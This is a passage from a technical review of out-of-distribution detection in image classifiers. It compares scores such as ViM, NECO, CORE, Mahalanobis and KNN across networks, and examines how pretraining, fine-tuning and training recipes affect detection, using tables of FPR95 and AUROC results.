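| Network | Score | Textures | iNaturalist | Average of four sets |
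|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiT | Energy | 81.09 | 84.47 | 78.48 |
| BiT | Residual | 97.66 | 76.76 | 84.14 |
| BiT | ViM | 98.92 | 89.30 | 90.91 |
| ViT-B/16 | Energy | 93.39 | 98.66 | 94.90 |
| ViT-B/16 | Residual | 92.21 | 98.57 | 92.93 |
| ViT-B/16 | ViM | 95.34 | 99.41 | 96.23 |

On BiT, the residual is excellent on Textures and poor on iNaturalist. The residuals average 8.16 in length for the texture images and 4.65 for the nature photographs, the shortest of the four sets. A close-up of a woven pattern looks unlike anything in ImageNet, while a photograph of an unfamiliar plant shares most of its visual structure with the ID images. Telling the plant apart takes information about particular classes, which the logits contain and the residual lacks. ViM combines the residual with the logits and beats either one alone in every column, but on iNaturalist with BiT it still trails ReAct (91.45%)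 and one other baseline.

On the ViT the residual adds less, because the energy score is already good.

### NECO and the claim that OOD features turn orthogonal

Ben Ammar, Belkhir and colleagues (2023), in *NECO*, proposed that collapse does something to OOD inputs as well. They added a fifth property to the usual four: as training continues, the mean feature of an OOD set becomes orthogonal to the mean of every ID class. Their measure is the average size of the cosine between the two,

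$$\operatorname{Ave}_c \left|\frac{\mu_c\cdot\mu^{\text{OOD}}}{\lVert\mu_c\rVert\,\lVert\mu^{\text{OOD}}\rVert}\right|$$

which should fall towards zero. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 350 epochs and fine-tuned a ViT on it for 6,000 steps, with CIFAR-100 and photographs of house numbers as the OOD sets. The measure converged to low values on both networks, and to much lower ones on the ViT. On a ViT-B/16 fine-tuned on ImageNet-1k, it was 0.2 or less from the start and fell slightly.

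If the OOD mean is orthogonal to all the class means, and the class means span the principal subspace, then projecting the OOD mean onto that subspace gives zero. The NECO score is the share of a feature's length that survives the projection $P$:

$$S_{\text{NECO}}(x) = \frac{\lVert P\,h(x)\rVert}{\lVert h(x)\rVert}$$

This is a residual score in another form. The squared lengths of the two parts of a feature add up to the squared length of the whole, so a high ratio means a small residual relative to the feature's length. Ben Ammar and colleagues then multiply the ratio by the maximum logit. The two-class example, with one more OOD input that is a tenth the size of the first, shows how dividing by the length matters:

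| Input | Energy | Residual | ViM | NECO ratio | Ratio × maximum logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ID, (2, 1) | 2.02 | 1 | −1.98 | 0.89 | 1.79 |
| OOD, (2, 3) | 2.02 | 3 | −9.98 | 0.55 | 1.11 |
| OOD, (0.2, 0.3) | 0.71 | 0.3 | −0.49 | 0.55 | 0.11 |

The residual and ViM both rank the short OOD vector as more familiar than the ID input. NECO's ratio is the same for both OOD inputs.

The evidence for orthogonality is weaker than NECO requires, because it concerns the mean of an OOD set, while a detector scores one image at a time. Suppose an OOD set has two features, (5, 1) and (−5, 1). Their mean, (0, 1), is orthogonal to both class means, yet each feature has a NECO ratio of 0.98 and so looks clearly ID. Ben Ammar and colleagues acknowledge that a zero score for the mean doesn't imply a zero score for every OOD input. Also, two vectors without negative entries are orthogonal only if no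 unit is active in both, which may be why the ResNet-18 never got as close to zero as the ViT.

The next table shows what each factor contributes to the average FPR95 over five OOD sets for ImageNet.

| Network | Ratio alone | Maximum logit alone | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 33.77 | 33.13 | 27.51 |
| SwinV2-B | 62.38 | 67.18 | 59.19 |
| DeiT-B | 88.76 | 67.52 | 63.90 |
| ResNet-50 | 84.83 | 78.15 | 71.36 |

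The product performs better than both factors on all four networks, so the ratio holds information that the logits lack. But it performs worse than the plain maximum logit on three of the four, and it is fairly close to chance on DeiT, a ViT trained by distillation.

These figures also somewhat overstate NECO's performance, because Ben Ammar and colleagues chose its subspace size separately for each OOD test set to minimize FPR95. For ViT-B/16, the size ranged from 140 dimensions for ImageNet-O to 490 for iNaturalist. NECO leads ViM by only 1.95 points on that network, and they kept ViM's subspace size fixed. They report that results are stable once the subspace is large enough, and suggest keeping 90% of the ID variance when no OOD images are available.

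### Both scores on 44 networks

Müller and Hein ran ViM and NECO on their 44 ImageNet classifiers. The table gives average FPR95 over the five OpenOOD test sets.

| Network | Energy | ViM | NECO |
|---|---|---|---|
| EVA-02 large | 22.6 | 18.0 | 21.8 |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet-21k, augreg | 33.7 | 26.9 | 32.4 |
| SwinV2-B, ImageNet-21k | 35.5 | 35.7 | 28.9 |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet-21k, augreg2 | 45.9 | 53.9 | 43.7 |
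| ResNet-50, torchvision second generation | 95.9 | 53.1 | 76.6 |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet-1k only, augreg | 59.6 | 63.4 | 59.9 |
| ResNet-50, contrastive | 47.3 | 72.0 | 47.8 |
| Average of all 44 | 53.0 | 41.9 | 46.0 |

Across the 44 networks, ViM's results range from a best of 18.0% on EVA-02 large to a worst of 72.0% on the contrastive ResNet-50. ViM beats the energy score on 35 of them, but nearly all of the gain comes from far-OOD images. On the two near-OOD sets, ViM averages 62.7% and the energy score 64.0%, which fits the earlier finding that images resembling the ID classes have short residuals.

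The two ResNet-50s show how much the training recipe matters. Adding the residual to the energy score cuts FPR95 by 43 points on the second-generation weights, where energy alone is useless, but raises it by 25 points on the contrastive weights, where energy alone is decent. Uneven feature lengths are a likely cause of the increase, since a residual grows in proportion to the feature's length. Scaling features to unit length made the Mahalanobis score work on the same network, but that is indirect evidence because it comes from a different score.

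NECO, which divides by the length, avoids the failure and is within a point of the maximum logit (48.4%). Across networks, it is seldom far from the maximum logit, which averages 49.0%. It beats ViM on ten networks, including all nine where the energy score beats ViM. So NECO is the safer of the two, but ViM gains more when the residual is informative.

### Are unfamiliar features shorter?

The simplest norm score is the length of the whole feature vector, with short vectors counting as OOD. A reasonable argument for it is that once a network classifies a training image correctly, it can still lower the loss by making that image's feature longer, because a longer feature gives larger logits. Training therefore stretches ID features along directions the network has learned to use, and an unfamiliar image may activate those directions only weakly.

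Müller and Hein trace the claim that OOD features are typically shorter to a 2023 paper by Park and colleagues, which showed it mostly on simple networks with very long training. The claim does not hold in general. The pattern described earlier, with long features for many NINCO photographs and short ones for noise, appears in ImageNet classifiers with and without pretraining on larger datasets. A score that increases with feature length would rank many of those photographs as more familiar than ID images.

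Layer normalisation weakens the argument further, because it gives every feature vector the same length before the learned gains and biases act. If all the gains were equal and the biases zero, a norm score would perform at chance. Real gains differ between units, so some variation in length returns, but it depends on which units are active rather than on how strongly the image drove the network as a whole. For example, with gains of (2, 1, 1, 1) and zero biases, the normalised vector (1.34, 0.45, −0.45, −1.34) has a length of 3.07 after scaling, and swapping its first two entries reduces that to 2.14.

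Some transformers also average over patches after normalising. The Swin-B that Yang and colleagues used for CORE, for instance, applies a final layer normalisation and then averages over positions to get its features. Two patches with vectors (1, −1) and (1, −1) average to a vector of length 1.41, while (1, −1) and (−1, 1) average to zero, so the length also reflects how far the patches agree. These effects complicate the explanation that plain images get short features because they produce weak activations, since weak activations alone can't shorten the feature in a network that ends in layer normalisation.

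Norm scores may still work if the model is trained for them. Müller and Hein describe methods that train the head on features scaled to unit length, then use each feature's original length as the score at test time.

### Scoring the two parts separately

Two papers from 2026 split the feature in two, as ViM does, but score each part on its own scale before combining them.

*Breaking Semantic Hegemony* (Peng, Peng et al., 2026) addresses a weakness of nearest-neighbour distances. Neural collapse concentrates the variance of ID features in the principal subspace, so differences there dominate ordinary distances and can hide an anomaly in the residual part. The paper's detector, D-KNN, scales features to unit length, splits them into principal and residual parts, and measures the distance to the k-th nearest training example in each. It then standardises both distances by their mean and standard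 deviation on ID data and averages them. For CIFAR-10, the principal subspace has the $C - 1 = 9$ dimensions that neural collapse predicts. For CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, it has enough dimensions to keep 95% of the variance.

Peng and colleagues prove that D-KNN's error goes to zero as collapse becomes complete, but they assume that the gap between ID and OOD distances stays fixed while the ID spread shrinks. Ordinary training doesn't guarantee a fixed gap, as with the unfamiliar input in the two-class example.

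The tests covered only convolutional networks. On a WideResNet trained on CIFAR-100, the split lowered average FPR95 from 36.8% with the usual nearest-neighbour score to 26.7%. For images of handwritten digits, FPR95 fell from 31.3% to 2.3%, although the energy score already had 0.01% there. On an ImageNet ResNet-50 the gain was small, from 57.1% to 54.6%, and ReAct did slightly better at 53.6%. The split lowered FPR95 on iNaturalist (62.6% to 47.0%) but raised it on ImageNet-O (64.9% to 74.5%).

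CORE, from Yang and colleagues, splits each feature differently, using the weight vector $w$ of the predicted class:

$$h_\parallel = \frac{h\cdot w}{\lVert w\rVert^2}\,w, \qquad h_\perp = h - h_\parallel$$

For each class, CORE averages the remainders $h_\perp$ of ID training images to get a typical direction. A new input's residual score is the cosine between its remainder and the typical direction for its predicted class. CORE standardises this cosine and the energy score on ID data and adds them.

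The direction of a feature's remainder, the part orthogonal to the class weight, can separate inputs that feature length and remainder length can't. Suppose the weight is (1, 0, 0) and the typical remainder points along (0, 1, 0). An ID input with feature (4, 2, 0) and an OOD input with feature (4, 0, 2) have the same logit for this class, the same feature length and the same remainder length of 2. The cosine between the input's remainder and the typical remainder is 1 for the ID input and 0 for the OOD input.

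This split also avoids the dimension problem, because it removes one direction and leaves 767 on a ViT-B. The remainder still affects the logits of the other classes. Under complete collapse, a class's centred mean would lie along its weight, so the remainder would hold only the part of the overall mean that doesn't lie along that weight. Yang and colleagues therefore attribute the signal to incomplete collapse. The cosine is on average 0.27 higher for ID than for OOD inputs on a ViT-B and 0.33 higher on a Swin-B, but only 0.09 higher on a ResNet-50.

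The table gives AUROC averaged over eight OOD sets. The first two networks are CIFAR-100 classifiers and the others ImageNet classifiers.

| Score | ResNet-18 | WideResNet | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 | Swin-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 80.3 | 77.2 | 82.0 | 79.3 | 84.0 |
| Remainder's direction alone | 75.3 | 76.3 | 84.3 | 82.3 | 88.2 |
| CORE | 82.1 | 80.8 | 86.7 | 84.3 | 90.7 |
| ViM | 80.3 | 78.5 | 82.4 | 77.4 | 89.6 |
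| Mahalanobis, unit-length features | 81.1 | 80.9 | 82.5 | 84.1 | 89.3 |

Scoring inputs by the remainder's direction works better than the energy score on all three ImageNet networks but worse on both CIFAR-100 networks. CORE outperforms both of its parts on every network, and unlike ViM, it does not fall below the energy score on the ViT. But it beats the Mahalanobis score there by only 0.2 points, and ReAct has a lower FPR95 (57.7% against CORE's 61.8%).

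For the ImageNet columns, Yang and colleagues gave every detector only about 1% of the training images, some 13 per class. That is enough to estimate one direction per class, but it severely handicaps nearest-neighbour scores, whose AUROC on the ViT rises from 44.8% to 77.8% with the full training set. ViM gains much less from the extra data and reaches only 78.1%, so the small sample does not explain its weakness on this ViT.

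## What does pretraining change, and is the comparison fair?

The networks in the earlier tables had very different training before they were trained on ImageNet-1k. EVA-02 large, which has the lowest average false positive rate in the 44-network grid from Müller and Hein, was trained first to fill in hidden parts of about 38 million images, then to classify ImageNet-21k, and finally to classify ImageNet-1k.

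"Pretraining" covers several changes at once. A network may learn to separate more classes, usually the 21,000 of ImageNet-21k, or it may learn from an objective that needs no class labels, such as matching images to captions. Either way, researchers usually fine-tune it on ImageNet-1k afterwards, which gives it a new 1,000-class head and adjusts the other layers. The fine-tuning settings also affect the features.

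According to Janiak and colleagues, Fort and colleagues found in 2021 that vision transformers and CLIP were strong at near-OOD detection, and improved further when given a few OOD examples or just the names of the OOD classes. Yang, Kar and colleagues (2026) report in *Beyond the Class Subspace* that Fort and colleagues also found that fine-tuning can reduce the advantage of pretrained features.

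### The same network with and without ImageNet-21k

Müller and Hein's grid has three pairs of base-size networks in which both networks have the same architecture and input resolution. One network in each pair was trained on ImageNet-1k alone and the other on ImageNet-21k first. The table gives average FPR95 over the five OpenOOD test sets, without and then with ImageNet-21k pretraining.

| Detector | ConvNeXt-B | DeiT3-B/16 | ViT-B/16, augreg |
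|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 61.4 → 41.7 | 59.7 → 55.9 | 64.3 → 46.5 |
| Energy | 90.9 → 40.1 | 82.3 → 54.7 | 59.6 → 33.7 |
| KNN | 58.7 → 37.2 | 66.1 → 40.2 | 65.5 → 54.3 |
| ViM | 52.8 → 29.5 | 44.7 → 41.1 | 63.4 → 26.9 |
| Mahalanobis | 54.2 → 33.6 | 51.5 → 39.8 | 49.6 → 25.7 |
| Mahalanobis, unit-length features | 44.6 → 24.3 | 46.7 → 32.5 | 48.0 → 28.3 |

With the extra data, every detector in the table improves on every pair, but by such different amounts that the rankings change. On ConvNeXt-B, the energy score is 30 points worse than the softmax baseline without the extra data and slightly better with it. Among the 16 detectors in the grid, ViM rises from 11th to 2nd on the augreg ViT but falls from 1st to 8th on DeiT3-B. ASH-S stays close to useless on all six networks.

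The extra classes also raise accuracy, by 1.9 points on ConvNeXt-B, 1.6 on DeiT3-B and 5.3 on the augreg ViT. But accuracy can't explain the whole gain in detection. A ViT-B/16 pretrained on ImageNet-21k with the original recipe is less accurate than the DeiT3-B without extra data (81.8% against 85.1%), but its FPR95 with unit-length Mahalanobis is 19 points lower, at 27.5%.

Pretraining also does not seem to work by making the features fit the Gaussian model better. On ConvNeXt-B with unit-length features, ImageNet-21k pretraining nearly halves the FPR95 but only lowers the class-variance deviation from 0.12 to 0.11. Pretraining more likely changes where unfamiliar images fall in feature space, because a network that has to separate 21,000 classes needs features for many distinctions that the 1,000-class task does not require.

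ImageNet-21k pretraining does not always help, though. On DeiT3-S, the small version, it improves unit-length Mahalanobis by only 4 points and makes ViM 4 points worse. The augreg pair is also less well matched than it looks, because augreg covers a range of augmentation and weight-decay settings, and the two networks may have been trained with different ones.

In a separate comparison, Janiak and colleagues found similar gains from ImageNet-21k pretraining for scores that use the features. ViM's FPR95 falls from 53.0% to 36.1% on the ViT and from 47.2% to 37.5% on DeiT3. The two studies disagree about the maximum logit. On DeiT3, it gets 5 points worse with pretraining in Janiak and colleagues' results but 12 points better in Müller and Hein's.

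These pairs make some comparisons between architectures look unfair. With unit-length Mahalanobis, the three networks trained only on ImageNet-1k have FPR95s between 44.6% and 48.0%. A ResNet-152 trained on the same data reaches 38.3%, better than all three. Much of transformers' lead in such comparisons therefore comes from pretraining on ImageNet-21k.

### Fine-tuning can undo the gain

*How to Train Your ViT for OOD Detection* (Müller and Hein, 2024) tested 296 ViTs on NINCO and on synthetic images such as noise. Of these, 222 came from a public collection of networks pretrained on ImageNet-1k or ImageNet-21k with different augmentation, weight decay and dropout settings, then fine-tuned on ImageNet-1k for 20,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.01 or 0.03. The other 74 started from CLIP.

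The Mahalanobis score on networks pretrained on ImageNet-21k gave the best results on NINCO, with FPR95 below 30% for the best networks. The maximum logit did worse on networks with the same pretraining, with FPR95 of about 45% to 60%.

The synthetic images were much easier for the maximum logit, which had an FPR95 close to zero on all the networks pretrained on ImageNet-21k. The Mahalanobis score's performance depended on the fine-tuning learning rate. For most checkpoints, the lower rate gave an FPR95 near zero, while the higher one never gave less than 30%. ImageNet accuracy did not reliably identify the networks that failed. Some of them classified more than 84% of ImageNet images correctly, among the highest accuracies in the study, while some networks with about 79% accuracy passed.

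The best settings also depended on the detector. The maximum logit usually worked better on NINCO when the network had less weight decay in pretraining and a higher learning rate in fine-tuning. The Mahalanobis score worked on both kinds of image only with more weight decay and the lower learning rate. Among networks with those settings, higher pretraining accuracy correlated with a lower FPR95 on NINCO (−0.72).

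Müller and Hein suggest that weight decay gives the pretrained features a useful structure and that a small learning rate preserves it. They did not test this explanation directly, but it fits the earlier comparison of augreg and augreg2, where only the fine-tuning differed.

With the plain Mahalanobis score, skipping fine-tuning was not better for any ImageNet-21k checkpoint tested. Before fine-tuning, some reached an FPR95 of about 40% on NINCO, better than any network in the study with CLIP or ImageNet-1k pretraining, but all of them failed on the synthetic images, with FPR95s of 40% to 90%.

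The relative Mahalanobis score makes fine-tuning less important. Janiak and colleagues found its largest gains on networks that had not been fine-tuned on ImageNet-1k. On two of these, an EVA-02 and a ViT, the score sometimes matched or beat its results on the fine-tuned versions. A likely reason is that much of the variation in an ImageNet-21k network's features is unrelated to the 1,000 ID classes, and the relative score cancels much of that variation.

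### Captions and unlabelled images

CLIP did badly in the 2024 study. The Mahalanobis score commonly gave an FPR95 above 90%, and ViM did not improve on the logit-based scores. Müller and Hein suspected that the cause was CLIP's training objective, which compares images and captions by cosine similarity and so may organise the features differently.

Later results make the fine-tuning a more likely cause. In Janiak and colleagues' comparison, a CLIP network fine-tuned directly on ImageNet-1k had an FPR95 of 41.7% with ViM and 41.1% with KNN, averaged over the five test sets. Adding a stage of training on 12,000 labelled ImageNet classes lowered these to 30.0% and 32.5%. The 2025 grid also includes a large network pretrained with SigLIP, which also matches images to text, and fine-tuned directly on ImageNet-1k. Its FPR95 was 28.8% with the plain Mahalanobis score and 24.5% with unit-length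 features, against 47.1% with the energy score. So good features for distance scores don't require 21,000 labelled classes, at least in a network of that size.

CLIP can also classify without fine-tuning. The user writes a caption for each class, and CLIP's vector for that caption becomes the classifier weight. Zhang and colleagues compared this "zero-shot" CLIP with an ordinary ImageNet-1k classifier, both using a ViT-Base. CLIP was substantially better at detecting far-OOD images, but neither model was clearly better on near-OOD images. They tested only two detectors, the maximum softmax probability and the maximum logit, because most others don't work with zero-shot CLIP, and they warned against drawing conclusions until someone designs better detectors for it.

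They also tested DINOv2, a transformer trained on images without labels or captions. They froze its features and trained only a linear head on ImageNet-1k. It clearly beat the ordinary classifier in accuracy and in every OOD test, including the full-spectrum ones. The pretraining must account for this difference, since the head is only a linear layer and the two detectors are the same.

Janiak and colleagues' results include a similar comparison for BEiTv2, which is pretrained to predict hidden image patches. After fine-tuning on ImageNet-1k, BEiTv2 has an FPR95 of 39.3% with ViM, against 53.0% for a ViT trained on ImageNet-1k with labels alone. With the maximum logit, the two are nearly equal (50.7% and 50.4%). In this case the benefit of better pretraining appears in the features but not in the largest logit, so testing only logit-based scores would have missed it.

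### What narrow training discards

ImageNet-1k is already varied, with animals, vehicles, food and furniture, but many classifiers in use learn from a single kind of image, such as microscope slides or satellite photographs. Yang and colleagues call such data single-domain. The images share a visual style that carries no information about the class.

They illustrate the problem with a linear model. Each input is $x = y\,a + s$, where $y$ is the class (+1 or −1), $a$ is the direction that separates the classes and $s$ is everything else. The features are $z = Ax$, and training minimises the classification loss plus a penalty on the size of $A$ and of the head's weights. Any part of $A$ that responds to directions perpendicular to $a$ adds to the penalty without reducing the classification loss, so training removes it. This is why the unfamiliar input in the earlier two-class example could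 land on top of class A.

To measure how far this goes in real networks, they use the effective rank, which is roughly the number of directions that hold the variance of the features:

$$r_{\text{eff}} = \exp\Bigl(-\sum_i p_i \log p_i\Bigr), \qquad p_i = \frac{\lambda_i}{\sum_j \lambda_j}$$

Here $\lambda_i$ is the variance along direction $i$. Four directions with equal variance have an effective rank of 4. If one direction holds 97% of the variance and the other three hold 1% each, the effective rank is 1.18.

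Yang and colleagues fine-tuned ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50s on eight single-domain datasets. On six of them, the effective rank was close to the number of training classes, as neural collapse predicts. For example, a satellite-image classifier with seven training classes had an effective rank of 8.1, out of 2,048 features. The images in the two exceptions, photographs of rocks and of waste, vary widely within each class.

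Fine-tuning causes the loss even when the starting features are rich. During fine-tuning on single-domain data, DINOv2's effective rank fell and its false positive rate tended to rise. The table shows the average AUROC of the Mahalanobis score over the eight datasets. The OOD images come either from other domains or from classes held out of training.

| Network | Other domains | Unseen classes, same domain |
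|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, not fine-tuned | 99.63 | 62.31 |
| DINOv2, fine-tuned | 91.36 | 72.69 |
| ResNet-50, fine-tuned | 91.21 | 72.35 |
| ResNet-50, fine-tuned with a DINOv2 teacher | 95.57 | 77.57 |

Without fine-tuning, DINOv2 separates images from other domains almost perfectly on average, and that average includes chest X-rays, which Yang and colleagues added as images unlike its pretraining data. But it does poorly on unseen classes from the same domain. Fine-tuning lowers its score on other domains by 8 points and raises its score on unseen classes by 10, because a network trained to tell tissue types apart is better at detecting a new type.

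The last row shows their remedy. While the ResNet-50 learns to classify, a second head on its features learns to predict what remains of DINOv2's features after removing the directions that separate the classes. This encourages the network to keep information that it could discard if it were trained on the labels alone. Both DINOv2 and the second head are dropped after training, so the detector needs no extra computation to run. The gains were smaller when the network being trained was DINOv2. Switching to supervised contrastive training made the Mahalanobis score perform worse on both kinds of OOD image.

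In real networks, narrow training weakens the useful signal but does not completely discard it, so some scores can still detect it. Yang and colleagues prove that distance scores fail if both ID and OOD features are nearly zero outside the main class directions. But in their measurements, OOD images had more of their features outside those directions than ID images in nearly every run. This is consistent with the performance of the Mahalanobis score, which magnifies directions where ID images vary little. With the ordinary fine-tuned ResNet-50, it reached 91.21% on other domains, compared with 81.74% for the energy score.

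### Had the network already seen the "unknown" classes?

The main objection to the ImageNet-21k results is that the classes in the near-OOD test set SSB-hard come from ImageNet-21k, so a network pretrained on ImageNet-21k has probably learned to classify them.

Suppose the okapi is one of the 21,000 pretraining classes. Pretraining gathers the okapi photographs into their own cluster, away from the zebras. Fine-tuning replaces the 21,000-class head, but with a small learning rate it may leave the cluster where it is. The Mahalanobis score then flags an okapi easily, because the network has already learned what an okapi looks like. This tells us little about whether the score would flag an animal that appears in neither dataset. The same objection applies to the 525-network comparison by Galil and colleagues, whose OOD images all come from ImageNet-21k.

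If this overlap explained the gain from pretraining, the gain should be largest on SSB-hard. The table gives the FPR95 of unit-length Mahalanobis on each test set for the same three pairs, without and then with ImageNet-21k pretraining. The SSB-hard column is calculated from Müller and Hein's near-OOD averages and their separate NINCO results.

| Network | SSB-hard | NINCO | Far-OOD sets |
|---|---|---|---|
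| ConvNeXt-B | 67.7 → 54.6 | 50.5 → 28.8 | 34.9 → 12.8 |
| DeiT3-B/16 | 72.4 → 62.8 | 57.2 → 38.8 | 34.7 → 20.2 |
| ViT-B/16, augreg | 75.3 → 62.3 | 61.3 → 35.7 | 34.6 → 14.5 |

The gain is smallest on SSB-hard for all three networks, partly because about 41.6% of its images contain ID objects. If both networks in a pair accept those images equally often, all of the improvement comes from the other 58.4%. ConvNeXt-B's gain of 13.1 points then becomes 13.1/0.584, or about 22 points, on the images that are really OOD. The corrected gains are 16 points for DeiT3-B and 22 for the ViT. On NINCO, the gains are 22 points for ConvNeXt-B, 18 for DeiT3-B and 26 for the ViT, so there is no sign of an extra benefit from the overlap on SSB-hard.

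The rankings also change on NINCO. On the augreg ViT, ViM's FPR95 is 19 points lower than the softmax baseline's with ImageNet-21k pretraining, but 1 point higher without it.

NINCO is an imperfect control, however, because some of its species may well be classes in ImageNet-21k, even though it contains no ImageNet-1k objects. The far-OOD nature photographs may also overlap with ImageNet-21k.

Noise and single-colour images avoid this problem, since they belong to no class in either dataset. On the 17 synthetic tests, unit-length Mahalanobis fails 15 with the ConvNeXt-B trained only on ImageNet-1k and none with the pretrained one. With pretraining, failures fall from 15 to 3 for DeiT3-B but rise from 10 to 11 for DeiT3-S, whose results on photographs also improved little.

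Seeing the test objects during pretraining also doesn't seem to be enough for good detection. CLIP learned from a huge set of web images, which must include many of the animals and plants in NINCO, yet the CLIP networks in the 2024 study did badly on NINCO with the Mahalanobis score. A decisive experiment would repeat the ImageNet-21k pretraining without the classes that appear in the test sets. Müller and Hein used public checkpoints, so their results can't show how much of the gain on natural photographs would remain without those classes.

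Overlap matters less when comparing detectors on a single network, since they all use the same pretrained features. It matters more when comparing networks, and most when using the results to predict how a system will handle something truly new.

### Is a classifier the wrong tool?

*Position* (2025), subtitled "supervised classifiers answer the wrong questions for OOD detection", makes a more basic criticism. It gives the example of a classifier that has learned only to separate cats from dogs, which may confidently label an aeroplane a dog if the aeroplane has the features that distinguish dogs from cats.

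The paper argues that scores based on the classifier's outputs measure uncertainty, which is different from being OOD. For example, a classifier may be uncertain about an image that could be either of two dog breeds, even though the image is in-distribution. It argues that feature-based scores have a similar problem because they measure distance in feature space, which is also different from being OOD. It concludes that combining features with logits, using larger models and more data, or training on outliers cannot remove the resulting errors.

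The argument is strongest for networks trained only on their ID classes, and the linear model of single-domain training is a precise version of it. A pretrained network has learned much more than cats and dogs, so pretraining can supply some of the features that the cat-and-dog classifier lacks. DINOv2's features separate other domains almost perfectly even though it was never trained on the ID labels, and a ResNet-50 that learns from those features during training keeps part of that ability.

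Pretraining doesn't make distance in feature space a reliable sign that an image is OOD, though. DINOv2 reaches an AUROC of only 62.31% on unseen classes within a domain. A network gives a new tissue type much the same features as a familiar one if its training never required it to separate them, and learning to recognise unrelated objects such as aeroplanes doesn't help. The best detector on NINCO in Müller and Hein's grid, which uses a large ConvNeXtV2 pretrained on ImageNet-21k, still accepts 18.4% of the OOD images.

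## Which parts of the training recipe help or harm detection?

A training recipe covers the choices that remain once the architecture and data are fixed, such as augmentation, loss, regularisation and schedule. A different recipe was enough to change the ranking of the detectors between the two ResNet-50s in Müller and Hein's grid. The two recipes differ in many ways, so the comparison doesn't show which ingredients matter.

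### 56 recipes for one architecture

*One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) varies only the training recipe. It tests 21 post-hoc detectors on a collection of 56 ResNet-50s trained on ImageNet-1k. One network uses the original 2015 recipe, 22 add some form of data augmentation, and 15 use adversarial training, which trains on images altered to fool the network. Ten use modern recipes designed for high accuracy, seven learned their features by contrastive or self-supervised training, and one has frozen random filters. The eight OOD test sets are the five from OpenOOD v1.5, two sets of small greyscale images (handwritten digits and clothing), and NINCO's synthetic unit tests.

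Averaged over all detectors, AUROC rises with accuracy up to 76.2%, the accuracy of the original recipe, and then falls. The rank correlation between accuracy and AUROC is 0.38 below that point and −0.08 above it. Over the whole range it is 0.04, so the two trends nearly cancel. The table lists eight of the networks, with figures from the supplement to *One Model, Many Behaviors*.

| Recipe | Accuracy | Average AUROC |
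|---|---|---|
| Strongest adversarial training | 54.55 | 70.62 |
| Original | 76.19 | 89.07 |
| Supervised contrastive | 77.37 | 79.02 |
| MixUp | 77.55 | 84.13 |
| AugMix | 77.63 | 89.72 |
| CutMix | 78.62 | 79.65 |
| A2, from the timm model library | 79.86 | 86.74 |
| Torchvision second generation | 80.92 | 74.33 |

The correlation of −0.08 is very weak, apparently because AUROC varies widely among the networks in the table that exceed the original accuracy. AugMix and MixUp, for example, give almost the same accuracy, but their average AUROCs are 5.6 points apart. High accuracy itself doesn't seem to harm detection, but some of the training methods that raise it do. The rising part of the curve also calls for some caution, because most of the networks there had adversarial training.

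Some of the rise follows from how logit-based scores rank misclassified ID images. Averaged over the 56 networks, the maximum softmax probability separates correctly classified ID images from OOD images with an AUROC of 90.72%, but misclassified ID images from OOD images with an AUROC of only 67.70%. The overall AUROC is the average of these two figures, weighted by the shares of correctly classified and misclassified images. If both figures stayed fixed, a drop in accuracy from 76% to 55% would lower the overall AUROC from 85.2% to 80.4%. For KNN the two figures are much closer (89.13% and 83.96%), so the same drop would lower its overall AUROC by only about one point.

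### How much depends on the match

Krumpl and colleagues also split the variance of all their AUROC figures by source. The type of OOD test set accounts for 34.22%, and the interaction between network and detector accounts for the next largest share, 21.05%. The network alone accounts for 9.69% and the detector alone for 7.08%.

The interaction is the part of the variance in scores that neither the detector's average nor the network's average explains. Suppose detector A scores 90% on one network and 70% on another, while detector B scores 70% and 90%. Both detectors and both networks average 80%, so all of the variance is interaction, and the averages are no help in choosing a detector. When Krumpl and colleagues left out the near-OOD sets, on which most detectors do badly, the interaction's share of the variance rose to about a third.

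ReAct and SCALE, which clip or rescale the features, get their best or nearly best results with the original training recipe, as do ASH and GradNorm. GRAM and fDBD are less sensitive to the recipe. GRAM, which uses statistics from several layers, loses 1.74 points on average when the recipe changes, and fDBD, which uses the distance from a feature to the classifier's decision boundaries, loses 2.17.

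Yet SCALE still has the best average rank over the 56 networks, 5.15 out of 21, ahead of GRAM at 6.54. Many of the recipes are close to the original, such as adversarial training with tiny alterations, and SCALE does well on these. It would probably rank lower in a collection with more modern recipes. Krumpl and colleagues advise using the top benchmark methods on networks with plain training, and distance or statistics-based scores such as KNN, GRAM or relative Mahalanobis on networks with strong regularisation.

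GRAM's good results also depend on the implementation. Zhang and colleagues measured a near-OOD AUROC of only 61.70% for it on the original ResNet-50, one of the lowest in OpenOOD v1.5. Krumpl and colleagues used a different implementation that follows the official one.

### Taking the torchvision recipe apart

Xiong looked for the cause of the drop in two widely used networks, torchvision's first- and second-generation ResNet-50s. The newer one is 4.7 points more accurate, but its AUROC with the maximum logit, averaged over near-OOD and far-OOD sets, is 72.84%, compared with 83.02% for the older one.

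The size of the loss depends on the detector. The last column of the table gives results for the newer network after Xiong retrained only its final layer, a repair explained later.

| Detector | First generation | Second generation | Second generation, last layer retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum logit | 83.02 | 72.84 | 83.08 |
| Energy | 82.68 | 52.88 | 81.83 |
| GEN | 83.31 | 82.46 | 83.10 |
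| ASH | 83.97 | 53.53 | 81.70 |
| KNN | 80.64 | 79.91 | 79.91 |

The energy score falls to near chance, while KNN hardly changes. Surprisingly, GEN loses less than one point, even though it is also computed from the logits. It uses the largest softmax probabilities, which don't depend on the overall level of the logits. So the newer network's logits still contain the information needed to detect OOD images, but detectors can no longer rely on their absolute size.

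To find the ingredient responsible, Xiong trained ResNet-18s from scratch on ImageNet-200, adding one part of the newer recipe at a time and repeating each run three times. The parts fall into those that change only the image, those that change the label, and those that change neither:

- Random erasing blanks out a patch of the image in one case out of ten. TrivialAugment applies one randomly chosen transformation, such as a change of brightness. Both keep the label.
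- Label smoothing replaces the label "100% dog" with roughly 90% dog and spreads the other 10% evenly over all classes.
- Mixup blends two images and blends their labels in the same proportion. CutMix pastes a patch of one image into another and divides the label accordingly. Torchvision's newer recipe uses both.
- Weight averaging keeps a running average of the network's parameters during training. The recipe also changes the weight decay and trains for longer.

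The table gives AUROC averaged over near-OOD and far-OOD sets, calculated from Xiong's separate figures.

| Added to the original recipe | Accuracy | Maximum logit | KNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 86.37 | 87.0 | 86.5 |
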